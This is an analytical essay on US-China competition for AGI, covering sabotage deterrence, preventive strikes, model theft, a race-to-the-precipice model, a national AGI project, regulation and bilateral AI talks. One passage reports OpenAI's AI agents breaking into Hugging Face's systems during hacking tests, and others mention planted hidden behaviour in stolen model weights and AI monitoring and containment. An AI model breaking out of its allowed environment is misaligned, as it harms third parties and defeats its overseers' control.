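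A threat deters a state only if giving in leaves it better off than carrying on. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. With s at 0.5, a state that carries on still has an even chance of success, whereas one that stops has none. Abecassis likewise thinks sabotage would do too little harm to deter a determined rival. To change this, the threat would have to include a punishment beyond the loss of the project.

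Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The threat would encourage the state to choose less dangerous methods, and protecting the project would use up money it could otherwise spend on research. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying that no state would build superintelligence, though they also believe that few states would continue in the face of such resistance. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides, while a race speeds them up.

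Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the attempt to gain total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as governments understand the stakes.

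Until it does, a government that bombed an American data centre would look like the aggressor to most Americans, who would see a company going about its business. The president would be under great pressure to strike back. The disagreement about who started the conflict could therefore be as dangerous as the sabotage. The threat of sabotage is most credible for covert attacks, where a government can deny its role, and least credible for missile strikes between nuclear powers.

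### Preventive attack before and after AGI

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could create such a motive. They consider war unlikely, but find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

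Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and has seen some of what it can do. It is therefore surer of p and L in the formula, and it may put C lower because it expects AGI to protect it from retaliation. If the United States reached AGI four months before China, American leaders might see those months as their last chance to stop China from catching up.

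Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology itself. Import AI, a newsletter that discusses the later version of the paper, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will soon transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but staying silent leaves them unprepared.

Uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might strengthen the pressure on leaders to act early, but it might also make them reluctant to take great risks, according to the summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. A president told that China may be three months or three years from AGI might order an attack as a precaution, or might decide that the estimate is too uncertain to justify starting a war.

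### Reducing the fear of coming second

Several RAND researchers would rather reduce the motive for an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. If each country shows restraint and assures the other that it won't use a breakthrough to subjugate it, both expect to lose less by coming second. But promises about superintelligence are hard to check, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a rival would believe them.

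Resilience requires less trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want Washington to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

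Suppose such preparations lowered the American loss from Chinese AGI from 100 to 50. At s = 0.5 and p = 0.3, an American attack would no longer be worthwhile, so China would also have less to fear. Washington could begin without an agreement, which is a considerable advantage because traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses. But nobody can say how much resilience would be enough against weapons that a superintelligence might invent.

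### Stealing AGI from China

CNAS wants Washington to rehearse intervention and prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI if China gets it first. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and opening diplomatic channels to China on AI.

Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who wrote the report, explained the reasoning at an event in early September 2026. He wants agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out now what intelligence they would need to justify intervention. The measures to consider range from diplomacy to strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of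 recklessness".

Rehearsing a decision doesn't commit a government to taking it, and an exercise may show that every military option is bad. RAND already runs exercises of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI series, in which participants face an acute crisis caused by advanced AI and discuss the response with a simulated national security adviser. But if Beijing learned that real officials were rehearsing strikes on its data centres, it might take the exercise as evidence of a plan to carry them out.

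Theft is much less likely than a strike to lead to war. It could also help the United States catch up. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had found a method that halves the compute needed for training, and could use it to train a model as good as Alder in 100 days with 17,500 chips. An American laboratory with 35,000 chips and the stolen method would need 50 days. The country with more chips gains more from a shared method, so counter-theft could quickly restore an American lead if China's advantage came from better methods. It would help less if China had moved ahead by building more factories or robots.

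Stokes considers such theft legally and morally justified, given China's alleged record of stealing American technology. He points out that it has been decades since the United States organised its intelligence services to gather technological secrets. They would need people who could recognise a valuable training method, and a way to pass it on to the engineers who could use it, most of whom work for private companies. If the government gave the method to only one company, the others would complain of favouritism, and if it gave it to all of them, the secret would probably leak. In 2015 the United States and China also promised each other not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. Washington would have to argue that AGI was a matter of national security, and Beijing could make the same argument.

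Stolen weights would be risky to use because a Chinese laboratory that expected a theft could plant hidden behaviour in the model, and testers have no reliable way to find it. Stealing methods would be safer because American engineers could test them on a model they train themselves. Much of the necessary knowledge may not be secret as long as Chinese laboratories keep publishing their weights and technical reports.

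### A declared policy against theft and sabotage

Gekker and colleagues propose a national deterrence strategy that, unlike MAIM, would threaten states for attacking American AI, regardless of what those states are building themselves. They point out that private companies own frontier models and that the US government has never said clearly how it would respond if another state attacked them. A foreign government may therefore conclude that an attack carries little risk.

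They propose a detailed, mostly classified policy to guide American agencies and a short public declaration to warn adversaries without revealing every response. Punishments could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. Researchers outside government could help by working out how severe the response to different acts should be, which existing laws allow it and how adversaries would interpret it. Officials would then have to get the National Security Council, several departments and the intelligence agencies to agree, a task not currently assigned to any office.

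The threatened punishment would have to be severe enough to make up for thefts that go unpunished. According to Gekker and colleagues, American agencies usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public. Suppose stealing a model is worth 10 to China and Washington punishes only one theft in five. Each punishment would then have to do China more than 50 in harm to outweigh the gain from stealing. If better detection and a willingness to act on secret evidence raised the rate to one in two, anything above 20 would be enough. Sanctions that severe would also hurt American companies, which makes the threat less believable.

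A public list of protected AI assets could also reveal to adversaries which targets are most valuable and most vulnerable. If the promises were very exact, a president would have to carry them out or lose credibility. Gekker and colleagues therefore want to keep some ambiguity about the response, as Hendrycks and Khoja do about red lines.

The United States would struggle to follow all this advice at once. It can't easily declare that sabotage of AI projects is unacceptable while preparing to sabotage China's. It could limit the declaration to its own and its allies' assets, as states often do, but China would have little reason to accept such a rule.

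### What is known of government policy

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted MAIM or said what stage of AI development would lead it to attack. The attack framework in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo and CNAS's exercise are proposals by outside groups. Secret plans may exist, since military and intelligence agencies routinely prepare for conflicts that their governments hope to avoid, and a lack of public evidence is little reason to rule out covert operations.

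American policy on protecting AI is better documented. Gekker and colleagues report that the Biden administration's national security memorandum of October 2024 made defending American AI against foreign spies official policy and a "top-tier intelligence priority". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for preserving the American lead and warns against letting adversaries profit from American innovation. Neither document sets out the consequences for stealing or sabotaging a model. The sanctions over the Google trade secrets in October 2026 show that Washington will punish some thefts, but they came more than three years after Linwei Ding copied most of the files.

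The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could help if a training run or data centre failed for unknown reasons. An American laboratory might suspect Chinese sabotage when the cause was a software fault, and a quick denial from Beijing would at least give Washington a reason to investigate before it responded. But the denial would not prove that China was innocent, because a government that had carried out sabotage would deny it too.

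## Speed, safety and a government-run AGI project

Most protective measures slow research. Compartmentalization keeps colleagues from combining their ideas, isolated networks slow down programming, and vetting delays hiring. But a laboratory that postpones these measures to move faster leaves its work open to theft. It may also fail to contain its own models, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

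### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skills at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI learned of this only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the most important training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards in the company's commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so OpenAI apparently had the necessary protection but had not extended it to all its research.

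After the incident, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked them one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better encryption of the weights.

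Many Astra runs were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety research to the new environments first. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had been delayed by some weeks.

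If all American frontier research stopped for two weeks, the United States would lose about 12 per cent of a four-month lead. OpenAI's pause set the country back less than that, because OpenAI continued some of its research and its competitors did not stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

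The new monitoring is a lasting cost. Automated detectors check what the models do and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems. When those raise the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory could then do only

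100 / 120 ≈ 83 per cent

as much of this work. American laboratories can probably afford that more easily than repeated pauses, because they have far more chips than their Chinese competitors but lead by only a few months.

OpenAI introduced these controls mainly because of what its own models might do, but some of the controls hinder spies too. For example, a network that a model can't break out of also makes it harder for an intruder to steal the weights.

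### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to explain why competitors might neglect safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

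c − s

wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI matters.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by neglecting safety.

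Suppose there are two teams, one American and one Chinese, with e = 1 and µ = 2. How much risk they take depends on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. By lowering its safety by a small amount x, a team raises its chance of winning by x/2. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains xs/2. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the half of all cases that it would have won anyway, which costs it x/2. The gain and the cost balance when

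s/2 = 1/2, so s = 1.

Both teams therefore take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will take risks to compensate. Each team chooses a safety level, s, equal to half its capability, c. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and therefore an average safety of 2/3, so the risk of disaster is one in three.

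At e = 1 the follower has nothing to lose and would give up all its precautions to win. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can stay ahead only by choosing a safety level no higher than its lead in capability. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen s = 0.75, and the risk would have been 25 per cent.

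Knowing the rival's capability helps if the leader is far ahead. Against a follower with a capability of 0.3, a leader at 1.5 can take every precaution and still win. But close races are common enough to raise the average risk to 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
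|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More knowledge can reduce the danger. If skill matters little and the teams are less hostile (µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5), the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. In every version of the model, though, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

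This result complicates the case for deterrence and arms control, which both require governments to see what their rivals are building. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Because their model leaves out negotiation and theft, and gives teams no chance to correct a mistake, its percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China. But the model explains why news that a rival is close behind could lead a laboratory to cut its safety tests short.

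### The case for one national project

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually means less risk. Some Americans favour a national AGI project for a different reason, to beat China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made this its first recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission emphasised partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy. A partnership could leave the laboratories independent, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was under military command.

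*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a complete US government takeover of AGI development, without saying whether it would be wise. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the companies stayed in private hands. Lawyers dispute whether the act could support this without approval from Congress or the courts.

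Security is the best argument for a single project. Private companies probably can't keep out the most capable states without government help, and one project would be easier to protect than several. Suppose that China has a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three American laboratories. The chance that it robs at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent.

With the same defences, a single project would face a 20 per cent risk. Even if China concentrated its spies on that project and doubled their chance of success, the risk would be only 40 per cent. But a successful thief would get the combined work of all three laboratories.

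A single chain of command could also react faster to danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent a system that American agencies created in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. She wants the AGI project's technical staff to report to its leaders at regular intervals, after every substantial increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Either group could trigger an emergency pause, and the leaders would not have to fear that an American competitor would overtake them during the pause.

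### Power, competition and provocation

Whoever ran a successful national project might control the only AGI in the world. Even if the AGI were obedient, a president, a general or a small group of staff could use it to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to block the training of new models, along with independent auditors and a plan for attempted power grabs from within. Such a board might struggle to resist a president who controlled its members' appointments. Speed and central authority also don't guarantee careful decisions. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department forced Fable offline without any interagency review.

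A merger would also end competition between American laboratories. Suppose that three laboratories pursue different approaches and that each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the next important method within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

A national project that followed only one approach would have a 30 per cent chance of success. The project could instead keep several teams, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for safety research, and give each more chips. But a single mistaken decision by its leaders could affect all the teams. Requiring security clearances would also exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI depends on.

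A pause also sets the country back less when several laboratories are working at the frontier. OpenAI could stop work on Astra while Anthropic continued, but pausing a single national project would stop all American frontier development.

Beijing might see a national project as proof that Washington wanted to dominate China. In the race model, if two American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory compete with an enmity of 0.5 and all know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster is 32 per cent. Merging the American laboratories lowers the risk to 23 per cent if enmity stays the same, but raises it to 42 per cent if the merger makes the two countries so hostile that enmity rises to 1. A national project would also give Beijing a single target for sabotage.

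The government could provide much of the extra security without merging the laboratories, for instance through the test attacks and the protected data centre that IFP proposes. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) later proposed a narrower kind of centralisation, asking Congress to consider a single agency for economic statecraft that would include the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury's sanctions office. Such an agency could make export controls harder for Chinese companies to evade, and it would not give anyone command over AGI.

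### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of racing often say that a leader has time to be careful. Anthropic makes this argument for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the argument holds in the race model if both sides know the lead is large. But a country can widen its lead either by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and these have different effects on safety.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous 28 points above today's best American model on Epoch AI's index. American models improve by 14 points a year, and Chinese models are four months behind. The table shows how long each country takes to reach the dangerous level, and how long the United States could then wait without being overtaken.

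| What happens | United States (months) | China (months) | Possible American wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress at 14 points a year | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| The United States speeds up to 21 | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| Both speed up to 21 | 16 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| The United States speeds up to 21 and China steals the model at once | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| China slows to 10 | 24 | 39 | 15 |

In the first two cases, China reaches the dangerous level after 28 months. By speeding up, the United States gains eight months to study a dangerous model but loses eight months of preparation before that model exists, so the total time for safety research doesn't change. If China also speeds up or steals the model, there is much less time. Only slowing China adds time. Chip controls and better security are therefore a better way to gain time than faster American research, provided that the United States uses the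 time to be careful.

Giving up early preparation for time with a stronger model could still be worthwhile, because researchers may not be able to tell from weak models how strong ones will behave, and stronger models could do some of the safety research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* sets out both reasons but argues that faster progress leaves less time to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Doubling the pace from 14 to 28 points a year cuts the time for an eight-point advance from almost seven months to less than three and a half.

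Tests for dangerous behaviour help only if the developer is prepared to stop when a model fails. A laboratory that fears losing everything by coming second has a strong reason to continue. Competition doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI stopped some of its work in August 2026, though it did so just after a public failure and soon resumed.

Technical safety research would also leave some dangers untouched. The paper lists five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

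- AI systems with goals of their own take power from humans.
- People misuse an obedient AGI to dominate others.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions add up until society can no longer cope.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

Better-behaved AI directly solves only the first problem. The others also require laws, agreements between states and institutions that can adapt, all of which take time. Racing makes this work harder because it encourages laboratories to be secretive, and the public can't hold them to account for projects it doesn't know about.

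### Theft and the payoff from racing

The paper also argues that racing may not produce the lead its supporters want. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and states can probably still steal models from American laboratories. The laboratories can't fix this within a few months. A government that spent heavily on speed and neglected security could therefore fund a model that its rival steals and uses as its best.

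This argument is strong against racing for permanent domination but weaker against racing for a temporary benefit, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. A single theft also closes the gap only temporarily. A supporter of racing could answer that the United States should secure its laboratories first, but protecting them from the most capable spies could take longer than the present lead lasts, and a country that did it properly would have to accept slower research for a while.

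*Against racing to AGI* treats the choice between racing and holding back as a two-country game. The numbers below are the United States' payoffs. The arrows show how the paper changes the usual view of the game to account for the dangers of a race and the doubtful value of winning it.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

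With the original payoffs, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the revised payoffs, according to the paper, racing is no longer the dominant choice, because if China holds back, the United States gets 3 whether or not it races.

But racing still never leaves the United States worse off in the revised table as long as China's choice stays the same. It gets 3 either way if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether American racing makes China more likely to race. Let a be the chance that China races if the United States holds back, and b the chance if the United States races. Then

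value of holding back = 3 × (1 − a)

value of racing = 3 × (1 − b) + 1 × b = 3 − 2b.

Holding back is better than racing if China is more than one and a half times as likely to race when the United States races as when the United States holds back. For example, if China has a 20 per cent chance of racing when the United States holds back, that chance must rise above 30 per cent when the United States races for holding back to be better. If China is more than two-thirds likely to race even if the United States holds back, holding back can't be better, because the second chance would have to exceed 100 per cent.

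The paper warns that its numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little. It also argues that neither country can assume the other will race. It concluded that there was no AGI race in 2025, since governments invested little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries and many of the best models were open. Some of this evidence had weakened by late 2026, when China was drafting export controls on its own models. But Beijing emphasizes using AI over reaching AGI first, which still suggests that American policy could influence whether China races.

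### Does regulation lose the race?

Many opponents of AI regulation say that safety rules would let China win. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this claim depends on three false assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that the resulting lead makes a country safer.

Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages can understate a lead, but estimates in months also show that leads are short. This supports his argument that a temporary lead doesn't justify permanently weaker rules. But opponents of regulation can reply that a rule that delayed every American model by four months could use up the whole lead.

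The size of the delay therefore matters. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and compares AI to the car industry, where environmental standards encouraged the development of electric cars. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and may not tell us much about AI laboratories a few months apart. OpenAI's experience shows that security work can cause real delays, but so can neglecting it. The company had to stop many projects at once after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Rules requiring it to monitor all its tests beforehand might have delayed it less than the pause did.

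Abiri's third objection is that weaker rules would harm security. He expects them to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier at first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with AGI they can't control. If both countries remove safeguards to keep up with each other, neither gains a lead and both face more danger. The objection is most convincing for rules that prevent accidents and theft, such as monitoring and security tests, and less so for rules that only delay American releases.

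### Pausing alone or together

American laboratories disagree about whether one company should slow down if others don't. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic published a warning about AI systems that improve themselves and called for a global pause. This is compatible with withdrawing the promise, since a global pause would also stop Anthropic's competitors.

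OpenAI slowed down without waiting for others to do the same. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgent need to prepare for similar AI development outside OpenAI. A laboratory that expects others to build equally dangerous models has a reason to finish its defences quickly, and perhaps also to keep its own models ahead.

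The Trump administration has generally treated restraint as a threat to the American lead. Abiri cites its 2025 claim that AI safeguards endangered "American technological leadership", and Vice-President Vance's warning that year that too much regulation could kill the industry. Vance also accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Yet the administration was working on a procedure for testing models before release when OpenAI delayed Astra. A White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily.

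A pause by every American laboratory would set the country back much more than OpenAI's, because the US lead over China would shrink by a month for every month of the pause unless Chinese laboratories stopped too. In a joint pause, each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. *Against racing to AGI* proposes combining such checks with penalties, possibly severe economic sanctions, so that neither side could gain by secretly continuing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a national AGI project to develop the technology needed for an agreement, including controls built into chips, so that its leaders could choose that option if they found they could not build AGI safely.

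## China's countermeasures and the talks between the two governments

A joint pause would need an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which began holding regular talks about AI in 2026. Meanwhile, both kept restricting what the other could buy or learn. China has its own export controls and also tries to keep AI companies and researchers from leaving the country.

### Rare earths and other materials

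China dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, which are used in chips, sensors and magnets. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the Ministry of Commerce require export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry began requiring them for gallium and germanium in 2023, and for seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs. Foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford had to stop production at a plant in Chicago.

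The ministry's Announcement No. 61 of October 2025 extended the controls to goods made abroad. The 0.1 per cent threshold was based on value, so a $30 cooling fan would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained three cents' worth of the listed materials. The ministry would have reviewed exports meant for advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, case by case. Froman quotes his colleague Rush Doshi comparing the rules to the American foreign direct product rule. China also restricted exports of its refining and magnet-making know-how, which would have made it harder for other countries to build their own plants.

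These rules never took full effect. Ten days before they were announced, Washington had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, each government suspended its new restrictions for a year, but the April licence requirements remained. The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times.

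China had therefore used rare earths to win a concession on American export controls, which tariffs alone had not achieved. But threatening to restrict rare earths has the same weakness as the American chip controls, because each threat gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. These take years to build, so Beijing probably has more leverage now than it will have in the 2030s.

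### Pressure not to buy American chips

Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

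There is less public evidence of direct orders to buyers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, but the regulator published no such order. Beijing then held up H200 purchases until mid-2026. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

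This policy guarantees customers for Huawei, but it leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power because Huawei can't yet replace the missing imports. Beijing seems to have judged that, for at least part of the market, a shortage is better than depending on a supplier Washington can cut off.

### Keeping technology, companies and researchers in China

The Chinese government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, the government added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in any sale of the app's algorithm. The draft of October 2026 would extend the catalogue to the weights and core methods of large AI models.

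A foreign buyer can also acquire technology by buying the company that owns it. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. China was claiming authority over a company that had left the country, much as the United States claims authority over foreign factories that use American tools.

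The evidence that China limits AI researchers' travel comes mostly from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might have them detained as bargaining chips. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if their departure could endanger national security, but no published rule applies this to AI researchers as a group. Informal advice is hard for outsiders to measure. Advising researchers not to travel probably protects methods better than banning the export of files, but it also cuts them off from conferences and colleagues abroad.

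### Beijing's view of the dispute

Chinese officials describe American controls as an attempt to hold China back under the pretext of security. When Congress moved towards attaching the three chip bills to its defence bill, the Chinese embassy told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The embassy said that supply chains result from the market and companies' choices, and warned against disrupting them. China's own rare-earth controls also disrupt supply chains. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce defended these controls much as American officials defend their chip licences, saying that the controls were not export bans and that it would approve applications that met the rules.

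Beijing denies the accusations of spying as firmly as those of illicit distillation. China's foreign ministry called the allegations about the businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such denials are weak evidence, since any government would issue them, but American officials have not published their evidence in that case either.

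China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration rejects this aim. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments can still exchange warnings without settling this dispute, but agreeing on common rules for all countries would be much harder.

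Chinese experts disagree about how useful the talks can be while the chip controls remain. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, argued at a round table in Shenzhen that AI should be mainly a field of cooperation and that both sides should stop defining national security too broadly.

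Others are more doubtful. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says the United States must deal with the friction it has created. In the same article, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University puts more emphasis on working teams carrying out what the presidents have already agreed.

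Asia Times (2026) describes a view in Chinese state media that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. On this view, further American curbs will only make China more self-sufficient. State media rarely publish criticism of Beijing's policy, so the range of opinion in China is probably wider.

### From the Beijing summit to the Washington agreement

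The two governments had already held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two sides agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). During the summit, Bessent announced a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, but no such protocol has been published. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days after the summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed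 that the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two governments would hold a dialogue about it (South China Morning Post, 2026).

The first session of the AI talks took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce described it as a dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. These officials already negotiate with each other, so they can start quickly, and they have direct access to their presidents. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either side could suspend the safety talks to win trade concessions.

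At the Washington summit a few days later, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In their separate lists of results, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

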